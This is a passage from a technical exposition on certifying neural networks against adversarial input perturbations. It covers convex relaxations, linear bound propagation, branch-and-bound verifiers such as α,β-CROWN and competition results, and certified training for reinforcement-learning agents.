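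Let *y*₁ stand for relu(*x*) and *y*₂ for relu(*x* − 0.5). The triangles give *y*₁ ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and *y*₂ ≥ max(0, *x* − 0.5). The difference *y*₁ − *y*₂ is largest at *x* = 0.5, where *y*₁ can be 0.75 and *y*₂ can be 0. It is smallest at *x* = 0, where *y*₁ can be 0 and *y*₂ can be 0.25. The relaxed range is therefore [−0.25, 0.75], two thirds as wide as the range from intervals. The relaxation still allows the rival an advantage of 0.15, so this proof fails too.

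The 0.75 arises because each neuron has its own triangle, so *y*₁ can take an averaged value while *y*₂ takes its true value at *x* = 0.5. The triangle contains averages of points on the bent line, and *x* = 0.5 is the average of *x* = 1 with weight ¾ and *x* = −1 with weight ¼. Averaging the outputs with the same weights gives *y*₁ = 0.75. If *y*₂ also had to use this average, it would be 0.375, and the difference would be only 0.375.

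The triangles of all the neurons, together with the weighted sums that connect them, form a linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Standard solvers find its exact maximum. However, each triangle depends on the values of *l* and *u*. Finding the tightest values takes two more linear programs per neuron, solved layer by layer, and a large network can have millions of neurons.

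### Linear bounds with adjustable slopes

Linear bound propagation avoids the solver by using only one line above each ReLU and one below it. The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line is *y* ≥ α*z*, for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The calculation runs backwards. To get an upper bound, the method starts with the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron by its upper line if the weight is positive and by its lower line if the weight is negative. The result is a linear function of the layer before, and the method repeats the step until only the network's inputs are left. The output then has an upper bound of the form *Ax* + *c*, valid for every permitted *x*. If each input can move by up to ε from its true value *x*₀, the highest value of this bound is

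$$A x_0 + c + \varepsilon \lVert A \rVert_1$$

where the last norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in *A*. The same procedure supplies *l* and *u* for the neurons in between, so the total time grows with the square of the number of layers.

For *g*, the upper line for *y*₁ and the lower line for *y*₂ give

$$g(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \alpha(x - 0.5) = (0.5-\alpha)x + 0.5 + 0.5\alpha$$

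With *x*₀ = 0 and ε = 1, the bound is |0.5 − α| + 0.5 + 0.5α. Everything now depends on the slope.

| Method | Upper bound on *g* | Bound on the rival's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 0.4 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.275 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Full linear program | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| True maximum | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Some early methods made the lower line parallel to the upper one, which means α = 0.25 for *y*₂. CROWN, published in 2018, chooses the slope for each neuron separately to keep the lower line close to the ReLU. Minimizing the area between the two lines gives α = 0 here, and the resulting bound is no better than the interval bound. So a slope that fits the neuron well on its own can be a bad choice for the output. A later version, α-CROWN, starts from CROWN's slopes and improves them by gradient ascent on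 the final bound. In this example the best slope is 0.5, and with it the method matches the full linear program without calling a solver.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes cannot lower the bound for *g* below 0.75. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that this limit applies to a whole class of methods that relax each layer's nonlinear step separately, including intervals, CROWN and many others. For ReLU networks, none of these methods can give a tighter bound than the full linear program with the tightest *l* and *u* for every neuron.

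A dual method attaches a multiplier to each of the network's equations and looks for the multipliers that give the best provable bound, rather than searching for the worst input. Salman and colleagues proved that this best bound is the same as that of the full linear program, even though a dual method can start from the exact network, without the triangle relaxation, and might therefore be expected to do better.

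They then measured how much the barrier matters, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows some results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Each figure is a bound on the share of test images that a network gets wrong for some perturbation within ε. The attack gives a lower bound and the relaxations give upper bounds, so a higher certified figure is a weaker guarantee.

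| Training and ε | Strong attack | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Full linear program | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On attacked images, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the relaxed bound itself, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The exact solver's column is unusually good evidence about looseness because it bounds the true share from above and below. For the network trained on attacked images, the true share is at most 34.37 per cent and the full linear program gives 61.59 per cent, so the relaxation is loose by at least 27 percentage points. The gap is at least 13 points for the ordinary network and less than 3 for the network trained to have a good relaxed bound, so looseness depends on the network as well as the method.

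Salman and colleagues also found that, on digit networks with ordinary or attack-based training, the smallest perturbation with which an attack fooled the network was 1.5 to 5 times the largest one certified as harmless. The comparison used only ten images from each dataset, and the attack may have missed smaller perturbations, so this is weaker evidence about the relaxation than the table.

### Relaxing several things together

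Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness. The scheme treats the range of each neuron in a layer separately, so it loses the correlations between neurons. Loose ranges in early layers make the ranges in later layers looser. Each unstable neuron also adds its own error. The example has one hidden layer and its ranges are exact, so looseness does not accumulate across layers. Its looseness comes from relaxing two unstable neurons separately. A relaxation that handled both together could include the constraint *y*₁ − *y*₂ ≤ 0.5, which is true for every *x*, and the proof would succeed.

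Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, found a way past the barrier that still treats one neuron at a time. The triangle describes a neuron's output as a function of the weighted sum *z*. Their relaxation uses the separate inputs that make up the sum. Take relu(*a* + *b*), with *a* and *b* each between −1 and 1. The sum ranges from −2 to 2, so the triangle gives

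$$y \le 1 + \frac{a+b}{2}$$

At *a* = 1 and *b* = −1 the true output is 0, but this inequality allows 1. The tightest convex relaxation over the square of inputs replaces it with two inequalities, *y* ≤ 1 + *a* and *y* ≤ 1 + *b*, which allow only *y* = 0 at that corner. The triangle's inequality is weaker because it is the average of these two.

The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and can reach 1,260 for a neuron with ten inputs. The algorithm does not need to list them all, because it can find the one that a candidate solution violates most in time proportional to the number of inputs, and add only that one. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also built the inequalities into a fast method based on linear bound propagation. It verified more images than the full linear program with triangles, which no method limited by the barrier can beat. The new relaxation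 makes no difference for *g*, because each neuron has only one input.

Semidefinite relaxation takes account of how neurons in a layer interact. It uses the fact that *y* = relu(*z*) is equivalent to *y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *z* and *y*(*y* − *z*) = 0. The last condition contains products of variables, so the method puts the products of all pairs of variables into a matrix and treats its entries as new unknowns. A matrix of true products is always positive semidefinite, a convex condition that generalises "not negative" from numbers to matrices. The relaxation keeps this condition but drops the requirement that the entries be actual products. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can be tighter if a layer has only one neuron, while in other cases the semidefinite bound is tighter. The matrix also requires a lot of computation, since a layer of 1,000 neurons has about half a million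 different products.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that relaxing neurons together does not guarantee exact bounds, however many are included, and calls this result a universal convex barrier. For example, suppose one layer computes relu(*x*) and relu(−*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1, and the next layer computes the smaller of the two outputs, which a ReLU network can do. At least one of the outputs is always 0 and neither is negative, so the smaller is always 0. But any convex set that contains the possible pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) also contains their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where the smaller output is 0.5. Even the tightest convex relaxation of the first layer therefore includes this point. The same paper proves that exact bounds are possible if the verifier first rewrites the network into an equivalent one, or divides the problem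 into convex pieces.

### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers use branch and bound. If the relaxed bound fails to prove a property, the verifier splits the problem into two cases and bounds each separately. It discards the cases it can prove and splits the others again. If it finds an input that violates the property, it stops and reports a counterexample.

Splitting *g* at *x* = 0 is enough to certify the decision. For *x* ≤ 0, both neurons are off and *g* is exactly 0. For *x* ≥ 0, *y*₁ is stable and equals *x*. The input to *y*₂ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so *y*₂ is still unstable, and its triangle relaxation gives max(0, *x* − 0.5) ≤ *y*₂ ≤ 0.5*x*. Therefore *g* lies between 0.5*x*, which is at least 0, and *x* − max(0, *x* − 0.5), which is at most 0.5. Together the two cases give the exact range [0, 0.5], so the rival's advantage is at most −0.1.

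The same split does not tighten the interval bound. On the half from 0 to 1, the upper bound on *y*₁ is still 1 and the lower bound on *y*₂ is still 0, so the bound on *g* stays at 1. Above *x* = 0.5, the interval bound on a piece is 0.5 plus the width of the piece, so the pieces there must be narrower than 0.1. The proof needs at least six pieces with intervals and two with triangles. Triangles therefore save time if each piece takes less than three times as long as it does with intervals.

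A verifier can split a problem into cases by dividing an input's range or by fixing a neuron as on or off. Splitting inputs works well for agents that observe a few numbers, such as the four in cart-pole, but an image has thousands of inputs, and halving one input's range changes little. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Splitting neurons always settles the question, at least in exact arithmetic, because the network is linear once every neuron's state is fixed. In the worst case, a network with n neurons requires 2ⁿ cases, and a verifier can run out of time well before checking them all.

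### How α,β-CROWN uses the splits

α,β-CROWN, developed by a group of universities led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. Splitting a neuron causes a difficulty for linear bounds. In *g*, "*y*₁ is on" simply means *x* ≥ 0, and the verifier can shorten the interval. In a deep network, the condition that some neuron in the fifth layer is on cuts the set of permitted observations along a complicated surface, and the formula for the bound can use only simple sets such as boxes.

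β-CROWN includes each split's condition in the bound through a multiplier β. On the branch *x* ≥ 0, the linear lower bound on *g* is 0.5*x*. Minimising this over the original interval from −1 to 1 gives −0.5, because the expression does not include the condition *x* ≥ 0. β-CROWN therefore subtracts β*x*, for some β ≥ 0. Since *x* is not negative on this branch, the subtraction cannot raise the expression, and the bound remains sound. With β = 0.5, the expression is 0 everywhere, and the lower bound rises from −0.5 to its exact value of 0. In a deep network, the verifier subtracts β times the split neuron's input during the backward pass. It adjusts α and β by gradient ascent and can handle many branches at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

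The developers have since added cutting planes to this core, which are extra inequalities that tighten the bound by excluding impossible combinations of neuron states. For smaller networks, the verifier can also pass the exact encoding with switches to a commercial solver. In 2025 they added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of the input set where the property is already proved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that this step more than halved both the problem size and the running time when verifying functions that prove a controller stable.

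### What the verifiers achieve

In the annual competition, the organisers run all verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. A verifier earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best verifier on each set of problems gets 100. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. In 2026 the main track had 24 sets of problems and a maximum score of 2,400.

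| Verifier, 2026 | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. The newcomer Vibecheck, in second place, came from two researchers at Stony Brook University who created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. In both years the organisers observed that the best verifiers combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

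SuperSimple shows what a verifier can do without branching. It first looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if all three fail. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs. The difference is not due to branching alone, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the designers of some problem sets had removed the problems that CROWN alone could prove. Simple bounds would probably look better on a random selection of problems.

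A sound method can have an unsound implementation, as the column of wrong answers shows. The count includes claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid. Rounding is another problem, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic but networks run with limited precision. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. A certificate with a very small margin may therefore not hold for the network as it actually runs.

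Time limits also leave uncertainty about larger networks. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, with 10,000 images each and up to 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 5 per cent of the images. Two of the networks faced the same perturbations, with ε = 2/255, and differed mainly in width. For the narrower network, the verifier certified 66.0 per cent of images and timed out on 6.6 per cent, so the true share of robust images lies between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent. For the wider network, it certified 60.3 per cent and timed out on 14.3 per cent, so the true share lies between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent. The wider network may therefore be more robust, even though fewer of its images were certified.

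### Is a tighter bound worth its cost?

A tighter bound leaves fewer unstable neurons and therefore fewer cases to split, but computing it can take more time than it saves. Zhao and colleagues tested several bounding methods on 85 problems with digit-recognition networks. They computed *l* and *u* for the neurons with each method, then gave the exact encoding with these ranges to the same solver. Each problem had a total limit of 20 minutes.

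| Method for the ranges | Average width of a range | Unstable neurons | Seconds for the ranges | Total seconds | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2,028 | 634 | 3.5 | 712 | 37 |
| CROWN | 96 | 302 | 3.5 | 349 | 62 |
| α-CROWN | 54 | 269 | 4.9 | 346 | 61 |
| Exact tightening | 12.9 | 102 | 121 | 202 | 79 |
| Exact tightening, a few layers at a time | 12.4 | 102 | 90 | 155 | 80 |

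Exact tightening solves the encoding with switches twice for each neuron to find its lowest and highest inputs. Computing the ranges takes more than 20 times as long, but the final step speeds up enough to reduce the total time. Methods with tight ranges clearly solve more problems when given the full 20 minutes, but CROWN and α-CROWN solve more under short limits because the slower methods are still computing their ranges.

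Even with the full 20 minutes, tighter ranges did not always lead to more solved problems. The ranges from α-CROWN were 44 per cent narrower than those from CROWN, yet they led to one fewer solved problem. A difference of one in 85 may well be chance, but it does not show a benefit. The last two rows compare tightening with only a few layers at a time against the full version. Using only a few layers should give looser ranges, because it ignores what happened in earlier layers. Its ranges were nevertheless slightly narrower on average, probably because a 30-second limit on each calculation stopped more of the full version's larger calculations before they finished. The full version gave a much tighter final linear program, with an average bound of −0.64 compared with −24.77, where anything above zero is a proof, but it took longer and solved one fewer problem.

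The times in the table were also measured on different hardware, with the fast methods running on one GPU and exact tightening on 512 processor threads. Ninety seconds on that many threads is almost 13 hours on a single thread, so a user with an ordinary computer would have to wait much longer to benefit from the tight ranges. These networks also had only a few hundred neurons, and exact tightening becomes harder with every layer it includes.

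Whether a tighter bound is worth the extra computation depends on the time available. An agent that bounds its Q-values before every action has a fraction of a second to do so, while a developer checking a finished policy can wait for hours. Many verifiers do not fix the tightness in advance. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first searches for a counterexample, then tries a loose relaxation, then a tighter one, and uses exact analysis only on the cases that remain unresolved.

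## Certifying one decision, and training policies that can be certified

An action certificate is a proof that no permitted false observation can change which action a deep Q-network picks. Let *a*\* be the action the agent takes in state *s* when it sees correctly, and let B(*s*) be the set of observations the attacker may show it. For each rival action *a*, a verifier computes a number *u*ₐ such that

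$$Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*) \le u_a \quad \text{for every } \hat s \in B(s)$$

The left side is the rival's advantage. If *u*ₐ is below zero for every rival, *a*\* keeps the highest Q-value whatever the attacker shows, so the decision is certified.

The verifier should bound the difference itself and not the two Q-values separately, because separate bounds can pair values that no single observation produces.

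During an attack the agent sees only the false observation, so it cannot run the check around the true state. With a norm ball, it can run the check around the observation instead, because if the observation is within ε of the true state, the true state is also within ε of the observation. If the agent's action is the same everywhere within ε of the observation, it is therefore the action the agent would have taken if it had seen the true state.

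### What the certification rate measures

The action certification rate is the share of states visited in test episodes for which the decision has a certificate. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2020 and measured it over 50 episodes of each of four Atari games. The rate describes only those episodes, because another starting position can lead to unchecked states. Zhang and colleagues point out that listing every starting position is impractical.

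A rate can be below 100 per cent because the bound is too loose or because the attacker can actually change the action. In some states, no verifier could certify the action. If two states are less than 2ε apart and the agent acts differently in them, the point halfway between them lies within ε of both. The agent can take only one action there, so at least one of the two states cannot be certified. For example, a cart-pole agent has to switch from pushing left to pushing right somewhere, and no state within ε of that switch can be certified.

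This matters less in a video game than one might expect. When a bright ball moves on a dark background, some pixels change by far more than 2ε, so the two images are far apart in the ℓ∞ norm even though they look almost the same to a person.

A high rate also doesn't mean that a policy plays well, because one that always pressed the same button would have a rate of 100 per cent.

### Continuous actions

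Continuous actions cannot be guaranteed to stay unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues use convex relaxation to bound how far they can move. For a robot with two joints, the bounds might be 0.47 to 0.53 for the first torque and −0.22 to −0.18 for the second. These two intervals form a box that contains every action the attacker can cause, and probably some that the attacker cannot.

A box is much less informative than a guarantee that the action is unchanged, because the effect of a changed action on the return depends on the robot's physics. A torque error of 0.03 may have no effect when a robot is standing on both feet but make it fall when it is in the middle of a step. Zhang and colleagues considered it too hard to propagate the box through the dynamics of all but the simplest environments. They used it to compare agents, and found that their training method made the bound a few times smaller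 than ordinary training did in all five of their robot tasks.

### Acting on the worst case

An agent still has to act when its decision has no certificate. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for this situation, called CARRL. It is an addition to a trained deep Q-network and leaves the network's weights alone. At each step it works as follows:

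1. The agent assumes that the true state lies within a box around its observation. The box can have a different half-width ε_i for each number, because a position in metres and an angle in radians have different errors.
2. For each action, linear bound propagation gives a linear function of the state that is never above the network's Q-value. Let *A* be its coefficients and *c* its constant.
3. The lowest value of this function over the box is the action's guaranteed value:

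$$Q_l(\hat s, a) = A\hat s + c - \sum_i \varepsilon_i |A_i|$$

4. The agent takes the action with the highest guaranteed value.

Suppose "left" has a Q-value of 80 at the observation but could be anywhere from 40 to 90 within the box, while "right" has 70 and could be anywhere from 60 to 75. An ordinary agent goes left, but a CARRL agent goes right because the lowest possible Q-value is 60 for "right" and 40 for "left".

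The later journal version by Everett and colleagues added a certificate for the choice. Whatever the true state is, the best action there is worth at most 90 and "right" is worth at least 60, so going right is at most 30 worse than the best action. An attacker may still be able to change what a CARRL agent does, which an action certificate would rule out, but the bound limits how bad the chosen action can be.

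Lütjens and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. The vehicle travelled at 1 metre per second and chose among 11 heading changes, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. Noise or an attack shifted only the observed position of the other agent. In one example, the two agents, each with a radius of 0.5 metres, tried to swap places while noise moved the observed position by up to 0.4 metres in each direction. The ordinary agent collided, while the CARRL agent with ε = 0.1 went around the other agent and reached its goal.

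Over 500 episodes per setting, a larger ε meant fewer collisions. Reward also rose until ε reached about 0.1, then dropped sharply as the vehicle began to run away from the other agent. Lütjens and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. A large box contains states unlike any in training, where the network's Q-values are unreliable. Even with perfect Q-values, every action may lead to a collision from some state in the box.

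In cart-pole, uniform noise of up to 0.25 in every observation reduced the ordinary agent's return from 199 to 141, and CARRL with ε = 0.05 raised it to 180. This is a good practical result, but little of it was due to the guarantee. Each of the four errors was within 0.05 only a fifth of the time, so all four were within the assumed box in about one step out of 600. In the journal version, an attack that shifted observations by up to 0.075 cut an ordinary agent's return to 105, and CARRL with ε = 0.1 restored it to the full 200. The box contained the true state in this test, but the attack was designed to mislead an agent that follows the ordinary rule, and one designed against the CARRL rule might have done more damage.

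Everett and colleagues repeated the collision task with the full linear program, which gives tighter bounds than the fast method, and the two methods chose the same action more than 99 per cent of the time for ε below 0.1. The choice depends only on the order of the guaranteed values, so it is unaffected when the bounds are loose by similar amounts for every action. A decision took 1.85 milliseconds with the fast bounds, compared with 0.30 for the network alone. The networks were small, with two layers of 64 neurons for the vehicle and two layers of 4 for cart-pole.

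### The objection that CARRL bounds the wrong quantity

Kumar and colleagues object that CARRL bounds the network's estimate and not the reward. Everett and colleagues have a partial answer. They concede that training will not produce the optimal value function exactly, and propose assuming that every estimate is within some error α of the true value and lowering each guaranteed value by α. This subtracts the same amount from every action's value, so the agent's choice stays the same.

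That reply preserves the decision rule but weakens the certificate. The upper bound on the best action's value rises by α and the lower bound on the chosen action's value falls by α, so the guaranteed bound on the loss in the example grows from 30 to 30 + 2α. For a trained network, α is unknown, and finding it would require the true optimal values that the network was meant to approximate. Everett and colleagues call convergence a major open problem in deep learning. α also doesn't cover the losses from an attacker who is active for the whole episode. An action certificate avoids the problem of wrong values because it depends only on which action the network prefers.

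### A cheaper guarantee that holds with high probability

The looseness of a linear bound comes largely from the ranges it uses for the neurons inside the network. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which estimates these ranges by sampling. It runs the network on random inputs from the perturbation set, records the values each neuron takes, and computes linear bounds from the recorded ranges. Sampling adds little to the running time, unlike the exact tightening that Zhao and colleagues tested. PT-LiRPA gave answers with at least 99 per cent confidence on some competition problems that formal verifiers had failed to settle.

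Sampled ranges are too narrow, so the final bound may be better than the truth, and the method is not strictly sound. Its guarantee is about random inputs. If a neuron's highest value in 10,000 random samples is *m*, the chance that another random sample exceeds *m* is about 1 in 10,000. But an attacker does not choose inputs at random. For example, if each of the 7,056 pixels in an 84-by-84 image can shift by between −ε and ε, the largest sum of the shifts in 10,000 random samples will typically be about 190ε, because most of the shifts cancel. An attacker can reach 7,056ε by shifting every pixel by ε. Interval bounds already give the exact range of a simple sum like this, so no sampling is necessary. But neurons deeper in the network can be just as sensitive to coordinated changes, and random samples may miss the inputs that an attacker would choose there.

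### Training with a penalty for changed actions

A network with ordinary training usually gets no certificates at all. Zhang and colleagues found a certification rate of zero for ordinary agents in all four Atari games, with ε = 1/255, which is one brightness level in an 8-bit image. They therefore added a penalty to the training objective, based on a theorem about the loss an attacker can cause:

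$$\max_s \left\{ V(s) - \tilde V(s) \right\} \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

Here *V* is the discounted return without an attack, and *Ṽ* is the return under the worst attack. *D*_TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability that the policy gives to any set of actions. The constant α (unrelated to the error α above) equals 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward.

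The theorem is a good reason to penalise changes in behavior, but it is nearly useless as a certificate. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward, while the discounted return is at most 100 times that reward if rewards are never negative. The bound therefore guarantees nothing if the attacker can change the policy's probabilities by more than half a percentage point.

For a deep Q-network, the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. The state-adversarial regulariser penalises the largest advantage that any rival action can reach within B(*s*) until it falls below a small negative number. Zhang and colleagues called the resulting agent SA-DQN and trained two versions. The first searches for the worst observation with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that improves a perturbation in small steps. The second uses the upper bound *u*ₐ from a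 convex relaxation, so training directly lowers the number that must be negative for a certificate.

In Pong, both versions kept a perfect score of 21 under attack. The relaxation certified every decision by the second version in all 50 episodes, but none by the first. The lack of certificates for the first version probably reflects the looseness of the relaxation, although the attack may also have changed some actions without costing any points. It does not show that an attacker could change every action. Salman and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers trained on attacked images, where relaxations greatly underestimated the robustness of networks that were fairly robust according to an exact solver.

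Relaxation produced the stronger agent on some tasks but not others. In RoadRunner, the agent trained with relaxation scored 44,732 under attack, and the one trained with PGD search scored 20,402. But on three simulated walking robots, agents trained by searching for bad observations earned higher returns under the strongest attack than those trained with relaxation. On Humanoid, the returns were 6,074 and 4,690. Training an Atari agent took about 15 hours normally, 40 with the search and 50 with relaxation.

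### RADIAL and the name "certified defence"

The state-adversarial penalty treats all changes of action alike, even if the two actions are equally good. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, weight each possible change by its cost. Their method, RADIAL, computes interval bounds on the Q-values and adds this term to the ordinary training loss:

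$$\sum_{y} Q_{\text{diff}}(y)\cdot \max\left(0,\; \overline{Q}(y) - \underline{Q}(a) + \tfrac12 Q_{\text{diff}}(y)\right)$$

*Q*_diff(*y*) is the amount by which the Q-value of the chosen action *a* exceeds that of the rival *y* without an attack, or zero if it does not. The second factor is the amount by which the rival's upper bound exceeds the chosen action's lower bound, plus a safety margin. Suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 80 and a lower bound of 70. A rival with a value of 60 and an upper bound of 75 has an overlap of 5 and a margin of 10, so it adds 20 × (5 + 10) = 300 to the loss. A rival with a value of 79 and an upper bound of 85 has a larger overlap but adds only 1 × (15 + 0.5) = 15.5, because its Q-value is only 1 lower than the chosen action's.

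The table shows scores without an attack and certification rates at ε = 1/255, all as Oikarinen and colleagues measured them.

| Game | Ordinary agent, score | SA-DQN, score | SA-DQN, certified | RADIAL, score | RADIAL, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1,325.5 | 1,237.6 | 97.6% | 1,349.5 | 98.1% |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 30.0 | 100% | 33.2 | 99.8% |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% | 21.0 | 89.4% |
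| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 45,870 | 60.2% | 44,495 | 99.4% |

These certificates come with little or no loss in clean score, except for SA-DQN in BankHeist and Freeway. RADIAL also trained faster, taking 17 hours against 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware. The rates are less stable than their precision suggests. For example, Zhang and colleagues had reported 47.5 per cent for SA-DQN in RoadRunner.

In Pong, the certification rate at one ε only weakly predicted robustness at a larger one. SA-DQN had a certificate for every decision at 1/255, but an attack with a budget of 5/255 reduced its score to −19.75. RADIAL had certificates for only 89.4 per cent of its decisions but kept its perfect score under the larger attack. RADIAL's loss allows overlaps between actions of similar value, which count as failures in the certification rate but may not lower the score.

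The opposite danger is that training produces an agent that is easy to certify because it barely responds to the screen. In Freeway, an earlier form of the RADIAL loss produced an agent with a certificate for every decision but a score of only 21.75, which stayed the same under every attack. In RoadRunner, when Oikarinen and colleagues raised the safety margin from a half to three quarters of *Q*_diff, the score fell from 44,495 to 4,870, and the lower score did not change under attack. They suggest that the requirement was too strict and the policy collapsed into a simple one.

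Other researchers call training methods of this kind "certified defences". Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the name because they find it misleading, since the method "cannot provide any certificates on unseen data". Training lowers a bound on the states it visits and guarantees nothing about other states. They did find in tests, though without a proof, that robustness to attacks carried over to new game levels. In the game Fruitbot, for example, a 5/255 attack lowered the score on levels outside the training set only from 26.1 to 25.8.

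The objection holds for training, but it applies less to the certificates. For a new image, whose label is unknown, an image classifier's certificate can show that the answer is stable but not that it is correct. An action certificate is not meant to show that the action is correct, and the agent can compute one for any observation, including one it has never seen. Training for certificates makes this check more likely to succeed.

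### Policies that cannot react too sharply

Another way to get certificates is to use a network whose design limits how much its outputs can change. A function is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm if changing every input by at most ε changes each output by at most ε. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses a network with this property, called SortNet, to score the actions. An attack can lower the best action's score by at most ε and raise the second-best score by at most ε, so the decision cannot change if the gap between them is more than 2ε. The agent can compute this certificate from the scores it already has, without a verifier or relaxation.

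Each neuron in SortNet adds an adjustable constant to each of its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and computes a weighted sum. The weights are fixed at (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. With ρ = 0.5, they are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Adding constants, taking absolute values and sorting cannot increase the largest change in any input, and the weights sum to at most 1, so each layer, and therefore the whole network, is 1-Lipschitz. An ordinary network could widen the gap between its scores by multiplying them all by ten, but that would also make them ten times as sensitive. The Lipschitz bound prevents this in SortNet, so training has to widen the gap using real differences between the observations.

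In SortRL, the method of Nie and colleagues, an ordinary agent first learns the task and then supplies a fixed set of states and actions for the SortNet policy to imitate. They do not train the SortNet policy directly by reinforcement learning because each layer needs a correction for its average output, and that average keeps shifting as a learning agent visits new states. One part of the loss rewards agreement with the teacher. Another widens the gap between the policy's action scores wherever the policy already agrees with the teacher and the gap is still below a threshold.

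Training aims for a gap of at least 2ε in every state. In cart-pole, only a constant policy could achieve this, because any other policy switches between left and right somewhere. The training loss therefore encourages this gap but doesn't require it. The built-in limit on how fast the scores can change doesn't remove all looseness. If the scores change more slowly than the limit allows, the true safe distance is larger than half the gap.

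### Why tighter bounds can make training worse

Image classifiers trained with interval bounds, the loosest kind, often have higher certified accuracy than those trained with tighter linear bounds. This is surprising because tighter bounds are closer to the true worst case, so one would expect training with them to produce more certificates. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) describes this result.

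Training a network with interval bounds produces weights for which those bounds are fairly tight, usually with some loss of accuracy. This explains how such a loose method can work, but not why a tighter one should do worse. Jovanović and colleagues found that it also matters whether the bound changes continuously as the weights change, and how sensitive it is to small changes in them. In their experiments, tighter relaxations tended to be worse in at least one of these respects.

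The neuron relu(*x* + *b*) illustrates the lack of continuity. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts *b*, so the neuron's input ranges from *b* − 1 to *b* + 1. CROWN gives the lower line a slope of 0 if most of this range is below zero and 1 if most of it is above, so the slope jumps when *b* crosses zero.

| | *b* just below 0 | *b* just above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 0 | 0 |
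| Interval lower bound | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN slope | 0 | 1 |
| CROWN lower bound | 0 | about −1 |

A tiny change in *b* makes the CROWN bound drop by 1, even though the neuron itself barely changes. Training takes small steps that follow the slope of the loss, and the slope doesn't reflect such a jump. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to modify the relaxations, and found that improving one property often worsened another.

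Later methods work around the problem. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need*, search for a damaging perturbation and compute interval bounds only for a small box around it. The smaller box constrains the network less, so the network loses less accuracy. But the training loss is no longer a sound bound for the full perturbation set, so a strong verifier has to certify the finished network. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, average the loss over small random changes to the weights, which replaces jumps in the loss with slopes. With this smoothing, tight relaxations beat the previous best methods on the same network in many settings. This supports the view that the loss surface caused the problem, not tightness itself. The gradient-free version takes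 a lot of computation.

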